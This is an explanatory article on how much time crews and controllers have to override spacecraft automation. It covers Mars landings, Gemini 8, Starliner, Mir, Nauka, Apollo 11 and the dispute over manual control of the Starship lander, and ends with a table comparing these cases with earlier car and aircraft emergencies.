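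The table shows how little time would remain if a fault appeared at the start of the landing and the controllers responded instantly. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, is a typical case.

| | Mars at its closest | Perseverance's landing | Mars at its farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way delay | 3.1 min | 11.4 min | 22.3 min |
| Round trip | 6.1 min | 22.7 min | 44.6 min |
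| Left of a seven-minute landing | 0.9 min | None | None |

When Earth received the signal that Perseverance had entered the Martian atmosphere, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, a command sent in response could arrive only in the last minute of the descent, too late to correct a fault in the parachute or the heat shield.

A faster computer on Earth would not help either, because signal travel alone takes up the available time. The override has to come from the spacecraft itself or from someone on board, as in the Apollo landings on the Moon.

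### Deciding before the landing

Controllers can still influence a landing by deciding early. They choose the site, simulate the descent thousands of times with different winds and faults, and correct the spacecraft's course on the way. They can also change settings shortly before arrival. In January 2004, NASA's team set the Spirit rover to open its parachute earlier because a dust storm had thinned the upper atmosphere of Mars.

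Engineers made more of these judgements in advance for Perseverance. They used photographs from orbit to map the dangerous ground around the landing site. During the descent, a camera photographed the surface, and the computer matched the pictures to the map to calculate the rover's position, then steered it to a safe spot within reach. The computer had to choose the spot because nobody could know in advance exactly where the parachute would carry the rover.

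Nobody can correct a wrong assumption once the landing has begun. In October 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli swung harder than expected under its parachute, and a rotation sensor stuck at its maximum reading for about a second. The software used that reading to calculate a height below the ground. The lander, still 3.7 km up, released its parachute and fired its braking engines for only about three seconds, then fell to the ground.

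A person watching live might have realised that a lander still high above Mars could not be underground, but signals took nearly ten minutes to reach Earth and the fall lasted about half a minute. The correction had to be in the software before launch, such as a rule to reject impossible heights.

### Safe mode

For most of the journey, a spacecraft has far more time. It coasts, and stays on course for days or weeks without steering. If its computer detects a fault it can't fix, the spacecraft can enter safe mode, in which it stops its planned work, switches off equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. A radio signal's 45-minute round trip is then a small part of the time available.

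On 4 July 2015, ten days before the New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The backup computer took over and put the probe into safe mode. A signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so controllers had to wait about nine hours for each reply. They still found the cause, sent new instructions and had the probe working normally by 7 July.

New Horizons kept moving towards Pluto while in safe mode, so controllers had to repair it before the flyby. A lander approaching Mars also keeps moving in safe mode, and it will reach the atmosphere on schedule whether or not it has been repaired. Controllers can exchange hundreds of messages with it if it enters safe mode a week before arrival, but they may have time for only one or two, or none, if that happens an hour before.

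Safe mode also works only if the spacecraft can keep itself powered, at a tolerable temperature and in contact with Earth. In November 2006, Mars Global Surveyor responded to a fault by turning so that one of its batteries was in direct sunlight. Months earlier, controllers had sent a command to the wrong memory address, which had also corrupted the settings for pointing its antenna. The battery overheated, the software stopped charging it, and NASA's investigators concluded that both batteries had probably run down within about 12 hours. That was long enough for controllers to send a command from Earth, but they could not see what was happening.

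Safe mode offers no protection during landing, because a lander that stopped to wait for instructions would keep falling. Similarly, a spacecraft that doesn't fire its engine on time to enter orbit around Mars flies past the planet. For these events, engineers generally disable the usual safe-mode response and program the spacecraft to continue through faults, if necessary by restarting a computer or switching to a backup and resuming the sequence.

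## Gemini 8 and Starliner: regaining control in orbit

In Earth orbit, a crew can act without waiting for a signal from the ground, and a spacecraft that loses control doesn't fall to Earth within minutes. In March 1966, a thruster on NASA's Gemini 8 began firing without a command, and astronauts Neil Armstrong and David Scott took 25 minutes to stop the resulting spin. In June 2024, software on Boeing's Starliner capsule shut off five thrusters as Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the International Space Station. Both crews survived, though Wilmore and Williams came home in a different spacecraft.

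### Gemini 8: a thruster that would not stop

The fault began 27 minutes after Armstrong and Scott made the first docking in space, with an uncrewed rocket stage called the Agena. The times in the table come from NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* (1966) and are counted from the thruster's first firing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thruster 8 fires for 4.9 seconds, stops for 4 seconds, then starts again |
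| 12 s | The crew make their first correction |
| 2 min 11 s | The thruster stops pushing |
| 6 min 54 s | It starts again |
| 14 min 46 s | The crew undock from the Agena |
| 15 min 18 s | Gemini's control electronics lose power, which disables the hand controller |
| 15 min 58 s | The crew activate the re-entry thrusters, but they do not fire |
| 17 min 49 s | The crew open the main thrusters' circuit breakers, and thruster 8 stops |
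| 18 min 37 s | The re-entry thrusters fire |
| 25 min 3 s | The spacecraft stops turning |
| 28 min | The crew briefly reconnect thruster 8, and it fires |

The crew noticed the problem quickly but took much longer to find its cause. They had not heard the thruster or felt the spacecraft turn, and it was dark outside, but Scott saw on an instrument that they had rolled about 30°.

An electrical fault was opening the valves of Gemini's thruster 8, but nothing in the cockpit showed which thrusters were firing. The early evidence pointed to the Agena. Its control system was running while the power to Gemini's own attitude thrusters was off, and controllers had warned the crew that the Agena might malfunction. At one point the crew thought they had switched off the Agena's control system, then saw a plume from one of its thrusters. The fault also disappeared for nearly five minutes, which made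 it harder to connect with anything they had tried.

According to a later NASA history, however, Armstrong noticed that the propellant for Gemini's main thrusters had fallen below 30%, which suggested that one of them was firing. But he had also been using those thrusters to counter the rotation, so the low reading was not conclusive.

The crew first blamed the Agena, but they undocked at least partly as a test. According to the 1966 report, by about 12 minutes they "seriously suspected" their own spacecraft, and they undocked to find out which vehicle was at fault. The undocking is often attributed instead to a wrong diagnosis, as in Smithsonian Magazine's *Gemini VIII's Near Disaster* (2021), which states that the crew thought a control failure on the Agena was likely.

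Undocking from the Agena showed clearly that the fault was in Gemini, but it also made the emergency worse. Without the Agena's mass, Gemini's roll rate rose from 5° per second at separation to 30° per second 17 seconds later.

Before undocking, the crew reduced the rotation so that the two vehicles would not hit each other. Scott also set the Agena to accept commands from the ground. According to AmericaSpace's *‘Serious Problems Here’* (2021), the Agena would otherwise have been unresponsive after the undocking, and nobody could have investigated it or used it on a later mission.

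### How close the crew came to losing consciousness

The roll peaked at 296° per second, or about 49 turns a minute. Some accounts give a higher figure, including a NASA summary that puts the spin near, and possibly above, one turn per second. The lower figure is probably more accurate because it comes from the spacecraft's recorded data.

From 17 seconds after undocking until the thruster stopped, the roll rate rose by an average of 1.6° per second every second. If the rise was steady, the spacecraft was rolling at about 120° per second when the crew activated the re-entry thrusters. According to the 1966 report, the crew began to feel vertigo around this time. The roll rate then more than doubled, and the crew's vision blurred.

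Smithsonian Magazine describes the Gemini 8 crew as in danger of losing consciousness. Neither astronaut did, and it is unclear how much more they could have tolerated. At the peak rate, a head half a metre from the roll axis would feel an outward force of about 1.4 g. The student pilot whom Auto GCAS rescued passed out at nearly 9 g, but the two cases are only loosely comparable because the Gemini crew were spinning continuously, which also disturbs balance and vision.

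The Gemini 8 crew could have lost the ability to stop the thruster before they lost consciousness. To stop it, they had to find the right circuit breakers, and someone with blurred vision and vertigo may be unable to read a label or reach accurately for a switch. Another minute of acceleration at the same rate would have added nearly 100° per second to the spin, so their time was limited even though the spacecraft was in no danger of hitting the ground.

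### The backup thrusters and the switch they shared

Gemini had a second set of thrusters, in two rings around its nose, for controlling the capsule during re-entry. They had their own propellant and valves, so a fault in thruster 8 could not disable them. But they did not fire until 2 minutes and 39 seconds after the crew activated them.

This was probably because both sets of thrusters normally took their commands through the same control electronics, which had lost power. The crew had switched that power off and on about two minutes earlier while looking for the fault. They later did not recall switching it off again, but they found some switches on the overhead panel in the off position. Moving another switch to "direct" bypassed the electronics, and the re-entry thrusters worked.

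The re-entry system had independent thrusters, but its normal controls depended on a part it shared with the main system. 737 MAX pilots had a related problem because the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled their electric trim.

Stopping the faulty thruster took too long as well. If the crew had cut its power when they activated the re-entry system, the spin would have peaked at roughly 120° per second instead of 296°. For the next Gemini spacecraft, engineers put all the main thrusters on a separate power supply with a single switch, so a crew could disable them before a spin built up.

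The recovery also ended the mission. The crew used three-quarters of the re-entry propellant, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and mission rules required an immediate return once they had used the re-entry control system. The remaining propellant, about 32 lb (15 kg), was enough for re-entry. They landed in the Pacific less than 11 hours after launch, before Scott could make his planned spacewalk.

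Controllers on the ground could do little during the spin. Gemini had just passed out of range of the tracking station in Madagascar when the fault began, and the crew were still out of contact when they undocked. Soon afterwards they radioed a tracking ship to report that they were tumbling, but they were already trying to stop it. Controllers contributed more after the crew regained control, when they chose a landing area, sent data for the re-entry and directed ships and aircraft there.

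### Starliner: five thrusters shut off

Gemini's thruster would not turn off, whereas Starliner's software turned off thrusters that the crew needed. On 6 June 2024, the day after launch, the capsule was close to the station when its fault-protection software shut off five of the 28 small manoeuvring thrusters on its service module. The software checks whether thrusters are working as commanded and stops using any that seem to have failed.

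NASA's investigators completed their report in November 2025 (NASA, 2026), and the agency published it the following February. They describe a temporary loss of "6DOF" control. A spacecraft has six degrees of freedom because it can move along three axes and turn about three. When 6DOF control is lost, the crew can no longer control all six, but some may still work. Extracts in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) show that Starliner could not move forwards and had weaker control of pitch and yaw. It could not dock unless some thrusters started working again.

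The software's decision was reasonable given the available data, because a thruster that does not deliver the expected push can upset the spacecraft's motion. But a weak thruster may be better than none. The fault protection checked each thruster separately, and the combined loss of several left the capsule unable to finish its approach.

NASA requires crewed spacecraft to let the crew fly manually, and Wilmore was using manual control when thrusters began to fail. He later said he held the capsule in position with the remaining thrusters. Manual control could not restore the failed ones, since a hand controller can only command thrusters that the software has enabled. He also said he was asked to take his hands off the controls so that the ground team could work on the problem.

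Controllers reset the thrusters remotely and fired them briefly to check that they worked. According to SpaceQ (2026), which reproduces the report's main technical findings, this recovered four of the five. The automation then flew the docking, about 80 minutes later than first planned. Controllers made the decisive override when they reversed the software's classification of the thrusters as failed.

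They also had to depart from the usual rules. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator when the agency published the report, wrote that "flight rules were appropriately challenged", according to NASASpaceflight (2026). He added that the outcome could have been very different if the thrusters had not recovered. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft transmit some measurements more often to make faults easier to detect and resolve.

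### Did manual flying cause the failures?

The investigators concluded that Wilmore's manual flying "did not specifically contribute" to the thruster shutdowns. They listed three probable causes or contributing factors. Some of the oxidiser, the chemical that burns the fuel, had probably turned to vapour before reaching the thrusters. Teflon parts in the valves had deformed and restricted the flow. The guidance system had also fired the thrusters a great deal.

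The investigators found that manual control was not a particular cause, but heavy use can still do harm because a thruster gets hot whether a person or a computer commands it. Starliner's two earlier flights, which had no pilot on board, support their conclusion about manual control. Ten thrusters failed in 2019, after a clock error caused excessive firing, and the software declared three failed in 2022.

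These flights also gave NASA and Boeing several years to find the cause. Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters could get hotter than engineers had qualified them for. The investigators found that NASA accepted the risk on the crewed flight without resolving this problem. Isaacman said the earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause or treated a failure as unexplained.

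### Why backing away could have been worse

Starliner needed thrusters to back away from the station, and would have needed them again for another approach or a return to Earth. That made backing away less clearly the cautious choice, even though it reduces the risk of a collision and gives everyone more time when a spacecraft has trouble.

The investigators praised the decision to continue. They found that withdrawing for a second attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the astronauts at greater risk. This fits the probable causes, since both would have required more firing from thrusters that had already failed under heavy use.

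Continuing was also dangerous, because Starliner could have hit the station if the thrusters had failed again during the last few metres. The controllers reduced this risk by testing the thrusters while the capsule was still at a distance. But they did not yet know why the thrusters had failed, and a recovered thruster could have failed again, so the successful docking does not prove that the risk was small.

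Once Starliner had docked, the crew could fall back on living on the station while engineers studied the flight data and tested thrusters on the ground. The capsule stayed in space for 93 days instead of the planned 8 to 14, and NASA then brought it back empty. A different thruster, on the crew module, failed during the descent. The remaining thruster for that axis worked, but according to the report, losing it too would have killed anyone on board. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

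Those months removed the need for a quick decision, but some technical teams still told the investigators that they had too little time to evaluate data between meetings. Others described shouting, and felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

### Hold points and closing speed

Spacecraft usually approach a station in stages, stopping at agreed hold points while controllers check that everything is working. Starliner waited outside an imaginary sphere with a 200 m radius around the station, which a visiting spacecraft may enter only with permission. Planners try to choose approach paths on which a spacecraft that loses all thrust will drift clear of the station.

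A hold point works best directly ahead of or behind the station in the same orbit, where a spacecraft moves at the same speed as the station and tends to stay the same distance from it. A spacecraft slightly above or below that orbit moves at a different speed and gradually drifts, so holding its position takes more propellant. Even at a good hold point, a spacecraft needs some working thrusters to correct small errors and keep pointing the right way. Unlike a probe in safe mode, it also has to avoid hitting the station.

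The time available for stopping depends strongly on how fast the spacecraft is approaching the station. The formula used for the Philadelphia crash applies here, with the distance to the station replacing the sight distance. The table assumes that the spacecraft is 200 m away and can brake at 0.05 m/s².

| Closing speed | Distance needed to stop | Time before braking must begin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m | 16 min 38 s |
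| 1 m/s | 10 m | 3 min 10 s |
| 3 m/s | 90 m | 37 s |

A slow approach gives controllers time to talk to the crew and try a reset. At 3 m/s, a gentle running pace, the spacecraft has less than a minute before it must start braking, because its thrusters are much weaker than a car's brakes.

Spare thrusters add to this time because the spacecraft can keep flying while people investigate a failure. They help less when one cause affects many of them, as overheating probably did on Starliner. Gemini 8's thrusters had no such shared fault, but its crew had to use propellant throughout the emergency. A crew can hold a spacecraft steady only until the propellant runs out.

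### Progress M-34: manual control without a good view

On 25 June 1997, the uncrewed Russian cargo ship Progress M-34 hit the Mir space station while cosmonaut Vasily Tsibliyev was steering it from inside Mir, using hand controllers and a television picture from the ship's camera. The flight was a test of manual docking, which Russia was considering as a cheaper alternative to its automatic system.

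That system used radar to measure distance and closing speed. Controllers had it switched off for the test because they suspected it had interfered with the picture on an earlier attempt. Tsibliyev had to judge the distance mainly from the size of Mir on his screen, where the station was hard to see against the clouds below. His crewmates looked for the ship through the windows with a handheld rangefinder but did not find it until it was very close.

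Like the image of the stopped Honda in San Antonio, the growing image of Mir gave little early warning. When the ship was 300 m away and closing at 3 m/s, Mir's image would have grown by only 1% per second, compared with about 8% for the Honda's when it first came into view.

By the time Tsibliyev could tell that the ship was coming in too fast, his braking could not stop it. It struck a solar panel and the Spektr module at about 3 m/s and made a small hole in the hull. The air leaked slowly enough for the crew to cut the cables running through the hatch and seal off the module. Nobody was hurt, but Mir lost much of its electrical power.

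In this case, the person who took over manual control had less information than the automation he was replacing, and he had last trained for the task months before. Leaving the radar on, or giving him an independent measurement of range and speed, would probably have helped more than a faster reaction.

### Nauka: an override that was out of reach

On 29 July 2021, about three hours after Russia's new Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, its thrusters began firing. The station began to turn, and neither the crew nor the controllers could immediately shut the thrusters off. Russian officials blamed a software fault that made the module act as though it should be pulling away.

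The station's flight director in Houston, Zebulon Scoville, later said that Nauka could receive the necessary commands only directly from a ground station in Russia. The next pass over one was about 70 minutes away, so controllers could not send the commands until then, although they could talk to the crew for most of the emergency. Gemini 8's crew had no voice link at first but could reach the circuit breakers themselves.

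Controllers instead fired thrusters on another Russian module, and then on a docked cargo ship, to push against Nauka. The station turned about 540°, or one and a half turns, before Nauka stopped firing. NASA counted 47 minutes from the loss of attitude control to its recovery, so the event was over before the next pass. It is unclear whether Nauka would have stopped so soon with more propellant.

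The station's mass of more than 400 tonnes gave the controllers time. It never turned faster than about 0.56° per second, roughly one five-hundredth of Gemini 8's peak rate, so the crew were in no danger of blacking out. The rotation still strained the structure, pointed the antennas the wrong way and twice interrupted contact with the crew for several minutes. A smaller station with the same fault and the same 70-minute wait would have turned much faster.

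## Landing on the Moon: Apollo 11 and the dispute over Starship's manual control

Three years after Gemini 8, Neil Armstrong was about 500 feet above the Moon when he took control from the lander's computer. A spacecraft in orbit can often wait while its crew look for a fault, but a lander this close to the surface must land or climb away within a few minutes, because hovering burns the fuel it needs for either.

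Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed safely on 20 July 1969. NASA plans to send astronauts back to the Moon's surface in 2028, possibly in a lander that SpaceX is developing from its Starship rocket. NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the crew would have enough control over the lander.

### An alarm the crew did not recognise

The lunar module's computer flew most of the descent while Armstrong checked their progress through the window and Aldrin read out the computer's figures. Most of the times below come from the annotated transcript in *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995).

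| Time before touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 min 29 s | The engine starts for the final descent |
| 7 min 14 s | Armstrong reports an alarm, then its number, 1202 |
| 6 min 47 s | Mission control tells the crew to continue |
| 3 min 21 s | Aldrin reports a 1201 alarm at about 3,000 ft; mission control again says to continue |
| 2 min 18 s | Armstrong takes over the steering |
| 1 min 9 s | The low-fuel light comes on |
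| 9 s | Mission control warns that 30 seconds remain before the fuel limit |
| 0 | A probe below one of the landing legs touches the surface |

Both alarms meant that the computer had more work than it could finish. Discover Magazine's *Apollo 11’s 1202 Alarm Explained* describes how the crew had left a second radar on so that they could find the command module if they had to abort. Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's transcript, writes that the radar flooded the computer with useless data because of the position of the radar's switch. The computer dropped less important work and kept steering.

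The crew did not know this, and Aldrin later said he was "very much in the dark". According to AmericaSpace's *The Eagle Has Landed* (2019), the guidance officer in Houston, Steve Bales, checked with his colleague Jack Garman and told the flight director that the landing could go on. The crew got their answer 27 seconds after Armstrong's first call. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so controllers on Earth could help in a way they cannot during a Mars landing.

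They were quick partly because a similar alarm in a simulation before the flight had led them to order an unnecessary abort. AmericaSpace's *Tranquillity Base Here* (2012) recounts that the simulation supervisor criticised the flight director, Gene Kranz, for acting without two independent signs of trouble. Bales then worked out which alarms would require an abort, and neither 1201 nor 1202 was among them. The 27 seconds were therefore spent looking up an answer and passing it on. Diagnosing the overload from scratch would probably have taken much longer.

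Aldrin also reduced the computer's load. He noticed that the alarm appeared when he requested a particular display, so he asked mission control for some of that information instead.

The alarms still distracted the crew. Armstrong would normally have started studying the landing site as soon as the lander tilted far enough for him to see it. He said afterwards that he was concentrating on the alarms and did not really look outside until the lander was below 2,000 ft, nearly a minute later.

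### Flying past the boulders

Armstrong then saw that the computer seemed to be steering the lander toward the area around a crater about 165 m wide, with boulders up to 2 or 3 m across. He could try to land short of it, turn to one side or fly over it.

Stopping short would have needed a lot of room. A lander slows down by tilting backwards, so that its engine pushes partly against its motion. If the engine is also supporting the lander's weight, the deceleration is

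**lunar gravity × tan(tilt)**

Lunar gravity is 1.62 m/s², so a lander tilted back 16° decelerates at about 0.46 m/s². Shortly after Armstrong took over, the lander was moving forwards at 58 ft per second (17.7 m/s) and would have needed 38 seconds and about 340 m to stop at that tilt. Armstrong instead brought it nearly upright, which kept most of its forward speed, and crossed the crater before tilting back to slow down.

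Armstrong and the computer shared control. He set the lander's tilt with a hand controller, and the computer fired small thrusters to hold it. The computer also adjusted the main engine to keep the rate of descent he had selected. Armstrong had to find a landing place and cancel any sideways drift himself.

Controlling the drift was harder. Below about 100 ft, the engine blew a sheet of dust across the ground, and Armstrong found it difficult to judge his motion against the few rocks he could still see. The lander began drifting left and backwards. He stopped the backward motion, but the lander was still drifting slightly left at touchdown. On later missions, the software could cancel this drift automatically, but according to Fjeld no commander used that mode.

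### How much fuel was left

The engine ran for 36 seconds longer than planned, almost entirely because Armstrong flew past the boulders. The low-fuel light started a 94-second countdown to a "bingo" call, after which the crew had to land within 20 seconds or abort. They touched down 20 to 25 seconds before that call was due.

Adding the 20 seconds after the call gives 40 to 45 seconds of fuel. The later estimate in NASA's mission report, which Jones cites, is also about 45 seconds, including about 20 for an abort. The tanks held about 770 lb (350 kg), of which about 100 lb was unusable. The five later crews each landed with roughly 1,100 to 1,200 lb of usable fuel.

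The crew may have had more time than this. Fjeld writes that fuel sloshing in the tanks triggered the light nearly 30 seconds early. If so, the two estimates agree partly by coincidence, and the lander could have hovered for more than 45 seconds. Armstrong could not have known that while flying, so he had to treat the countdown as correct.

### When an abort is no longer possible

While fuel remained, the crew could abort by using the descent engine to climb. If it ran out, they would have to drop the lower half of the lander and fire a separate ascent engine. The lander would keep falling until that engine stopped its descent, so it needed some height to spare:

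**height needed = *vt* + ½*gt*² + (*v* + *gt*)² ÷ 2*a***

Here *v* is the speed of descent, *t* the time without thrust, *g* lunar gravity and *a* the net upward acceleration once the ascent engine is running. The table uses an illustrative value of 1.6 m/s² for *a*.

| Speed of descent | Height needed with 1 s without thrust | Height needed with 2 s without thrust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 4 m | 11 m |
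| 3 m/s | 10 m | 21 m |
| 5 m/s | 20 m | 34 m |

Below this height, the crew can no longer escape an engine failure by aborting, but they may still be able to land. Fjeld suggests that a crew 50 ft up at the "bingo" call could have continued if they had no sideways motion and a good landing spot below. Between 70 and 100 ft, continuing would have been risky, and above 100 ft they would have had to abort.

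Armstrong later calculated that if the engine had run out of fuel when his eyes were 40 ft above the surface, the footpads would have been 24 ft up and hit at about 16 ft per second. He would have preferred that fall to an abort. Fjeld is less optimistic, because the landing gear was designed only for falls of up to about 10 ft.

Hovering gave Armstrong time to choose a site, but each second made it more likely that he would have to give up the landing. If he had still been searching at 200 ft when the countdown ended, an abort would have been the only safe choice.

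### What NASA requires

The lunar module was about 23 ft tall. Blue Origin's Blue Moon will be about 53 ft tall, and SpaceX's lander will be 171 ft (52 m) tall, with the crew near the top.

NASA's current human-rating standard, published in December 2023, sets the technical conditions for spacecraft that carry people (NASA, 2023). The crew must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude manually, except during the climb through Earth's atmosphere if the loads and heating leave too little margin for manual control to be useful. Manual flying must also earn one of the three best ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, a ten-point scale that test pilots use to judge how easily a craft handles.

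SpaceX signed its lander contract in 2021, so the contract may word the requirement differently. But NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency, describes the requirement similarly, as a capability for manual control in all phases of flight.

### Why NASA and SpaceX disagree

NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reported the dispute on 10 March 2026 in *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*. The OIG credits NASA with controlling costs but warns of delays and risks to the crew. According to ArcaMax, the auditors wrote that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the company is meeting "the intent" of the manual control requirement.

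The word "intent" suggests that they disagree about what counts as manual control. An abort button or a screen for choosing another landing site gives the crew some authority, but neither lets a pilot steer around a boulder. SpaceX does not appear to have explained its position publicly, so it is unclear which controls it proposes or why it considers them sufficient.

NASA's own tracking of the risk showed a "worsening trend", according to auditors quoted in *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). This was probably because the design was advancing without an agreed solution. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an opinion essay critical of Starship, says the landing could end up more automated than NASA's safety teams want.

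The next deadline was the critical design review, at which engineers settle the detailed design before building the flight vehicle. The OIG warned that if the two sides had no concrete solution by then, automation might become the only way to land, or the project might need major changes late in development that would threaten the schedule. The auditors thought this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver.

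SpaceX has had such a waiver before, for its Crew Dragon capsule. ArcaMax reports that the capsule has always docked with the International Space Station automatically. The waiver still left some manual control, since the astronaut Doug Hurley steered the capsule by touchscreen in a test on its first crewed flight in 2020.

Crew Dragon is a weak precedent for a lunar lander. SpaceX flew a cargo version of Dragon for years before carrying people, but it will not have that experience with the Starship lander. A capsule approaching a station can also wait at a hold point. The OIG recommended that NASA look for lessons in the earlier waiver, and NASA agreed.

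When the OIG published its report, Blue Origin and NASA had yet to make key decisions about manual control of Blue Moon, so the auditors could not judge whether the lander would comply.

### The position in late 2026

The Journal of Space Commerce reported that the Starship lander's design review had moved to August 2026. It is unclear whether the review took place then or settled the question. In May, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* described the disagreement as ongoing. No settlement or waiver appears to have become public by early November.

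NASA has also put off choosing which company's lander will carry the first crew. In October, its Artemis programme manager, Jeremy Parsons, said the agency would wait as long as possible to decide, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. The choice was still open on 3 November, when *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need to get* (Dinner, 2026) described the mission's refuelling plans. If NASA picks Blue Moon for that flight, it will have longer to settle the dispute with SpaceX.

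Artemis III, a test flight in Earth orbit in 2027, will do little to resolve the dispute over Starship's manual control. Astronauts will dock with test versions of both landers and enter Blue Moon, but the Starship they visit will have no crew cabin. In *NASA’S Human Landing System*, Creech lists "crew-in-the-loop testing" as part of SpaceX's progress. This shows that people are taking part in tests, but not how much of the landing they can control.

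The Space Review reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2025 that delays to Starship could leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to learn its controls. China seems further along with training. Jatan.Space's *Moon Monday Issue 276* reports that Chinese astronauts already practise in a simulator of their Lanyue lander, with manual controls that can override the automatic touchdown.

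### The case for manual control: failures nobody foresaw

Engineers can program a lander to handle only the failures they have thought of. On Apollo 11, the radar overloaded the computer, and sloshing fuel disturbed both the lander's motion and its fuel warning. The lander came down about four miles beyond its target, partly because leftover air in the docking tunnel had pushed it slightly when it undocked. Nobody had prepared for that combination, but Armstrong could still look out the window and find a clear patch of ground.

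Landing at the lunar south pole, where NASA wants to go, is harder. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that slopes there reach 20°, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate a slope of 8°. NASA's inspector general warned that Starship's momentum could tip it over after touchdown, and NASA would have no way to rescue a stranded crew. Two much smaller uncrewed landers built by Intuitive Machines ended up on their sides in the region in 2024 and 2025.

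The OIG also points out that all six Apollo crews who landed used manual control. This shows that trained pilots could land that way, but not that the computer would have crashed the lander each time. Aldrin said he and Armstrong had planned to take over at about 500 ft anyway.

Even Armstrong's landing is weaker evidence for manual control than it seems. He told mission control that the computer was taking them "right into a football-field-sized crater", according to NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal*. He judged this by matching a number from the computer to marks on his window while the lander was swaying. According to Fjeld, later analysis put the computer's target more than 500 ft from where Armstrong thought it was. Nobody knows whether the lander would have come down on level ground there.

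Six successes are also too few to establish that manual landings are safe. A method that failed 39% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding six times in a row. The same problem affects the uncrewed test landing that NASA requires before anyone flies, since an automated system that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing a single test.

### The case against: time, size and human error

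The argument for leaving the landing to the computer does not depend on SpaceX's own statements. Starship's crew will sit more than 115 ft above the ground even after touchdown. Dust made it hard for Armstrong to judge his drift from a much lower cabin, so a Starship pilot would probably depend on cameras and instruments. The computer can use the same measurements without the delay of a pilot reading them.

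Changing the landing site also takes time. A hovering lander that tilts 10° one way to speed up and 10° the other way to slow down needs about 37 seconds to move 100 m sideways and stop, plus the time it takes to tilt. A tall, heavy vehicle is likely to tilt slowly. Starship will also land and take off as one vehicle, so hovering could use fuel the crew need to return to orbit. If an engine failure cuts all thrust 30 m up, the lander hits the ground in about six seconds.

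People can also make a landing worse. On Apollo 12, Pete Conrad redirected the computer towards a different spot, found himself too far along, and had to fly around a crater. Fjeld thinks Conrad would have done better to leave the target alone until just before the crater and then take manual control.

The clearest warning is the loss of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built to carry tourists to the edge of space for Virgin Galactic. Its tail pivoted upwards to slow its descent, and the co-pilot had to unlock it during the climb, after the craft passed Mach 1.4. On a test flight on 31 October 2014, co-pilot Michael Alsbury unlocked it at about Mach 0.8. The air forced the tail up and the craft broke apart, killing him and seriously injuring the pilot.

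Unlocking the tail was always Alsbury's job, so he was not overriding automation. But the crash shows how dangerous a control can be when a pilot can use it at the wrong moment. The NTSB concluded that Scaled Composites had failed to consider that a single human error could destroy the craft. The company had relied on pilots to act correctly, much as Boeing did with MCAS.

Whether manual control makes a landing safer depends on how often crews would save a failing landing and how often they would ruin a good one. Suppose the automation fails in one landing in 100 and the crew can save half of those. Manual control would then prevent one loss per 200 landings, a fifth of NASA's 1-in-40 threshold for crew risk in lunar operations. But if crews also caused more than one loss per 200 landings by taking over when the computer would have landed safely, manual control would increase their overall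 risk. There have been too few lunar landings to measure either rate.

Designers can reduce the risk of pilot error without removing the manual controls. After the SpaceShipTwo crash, Virgin Galactic added a device that stops pilots from unlocking the tail too early. Apollo's computer kept the lander steady while Armstrong chose where to go, so he could change the landing site without balancing the craft on its engine himself.

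## How the three domains differ and what they share

The emergencies described so far range from a dive that took less than ten seconds to an approach that controllers could delay for more than an hour. The table compares the main ones. M marks times measured by a recorder or clock, R marks times reconstructed by investigators or a later calculation, and A marks times assumed by designers.

| Case and failure | Time available | Time used | Who could act | Nearest fallback state | Outcome |
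|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio: BlueCruise did not brake for a stopped car | Nearly 10 s (R) | No response (M) | Driver | Stopped car | 1 killed |
| Philadelphia: the same failure | At most 3 s (R) | No response (M) | Driver | Stopped car | 2 killed |
| Tongling: the SU7 warned late of a barrier | 0 to 1.7 s from the warning (R) | About 1 s (M) | Driver | Stopped car | 3 killed |
| 737 MAX, three flights: MCAS pushed the nose down | About 25 s until the column was too heavy; minutes with retrimming (R) | 9 to 12 s to the first correction (M) | Two pilots | On a runway | 1 landing, 2 crashes, 346 killed |
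| Air France 447: the speed readings failed | Nearly 3.5 min (R) | No recovery in 4 min 23 s (M) | Two pilots, then three | On a runway | 228 killed |
| Qantas 72: computers pitched the aircraft down | 1 to 2 s to prevent injuries (R) | Captain pulled back at once (M) | Pilots | On a runway | 119 injured |
| F-16 over Arizona: the pilot passed out | Under 10 s (M) | Until about 1.5 s was left (A) | Auto GCAS | On a runway | Pilot survived |
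| Soyuz MS-10: a booster struck the core | Unknown | 4 to 5 s (R) | Escape system | Capsule on the ground | Both crew survived |
| Schiaparelli: a false height reading | Under half a minute (R) | No override possible | Onboard computer | None | Lander lost |
| Gemini 8: a thruster stuck on | Unknown | 17 min 49 s to stop it (M) | Two astronauts | Drifting without spin | Crew survived |
| Starliner: software shut off five thrusters | Unknown | Docked 80 min late (M) | Crew and controllers | Holding near the station, or docked | Crew survived |
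| Apollo 11: the computer steered towards boulders | About 3 min of fuel from takeover (R) | Landed after 2 min 18 s (M) | Crew, with help from controllers | Lunar orbit | Landed |

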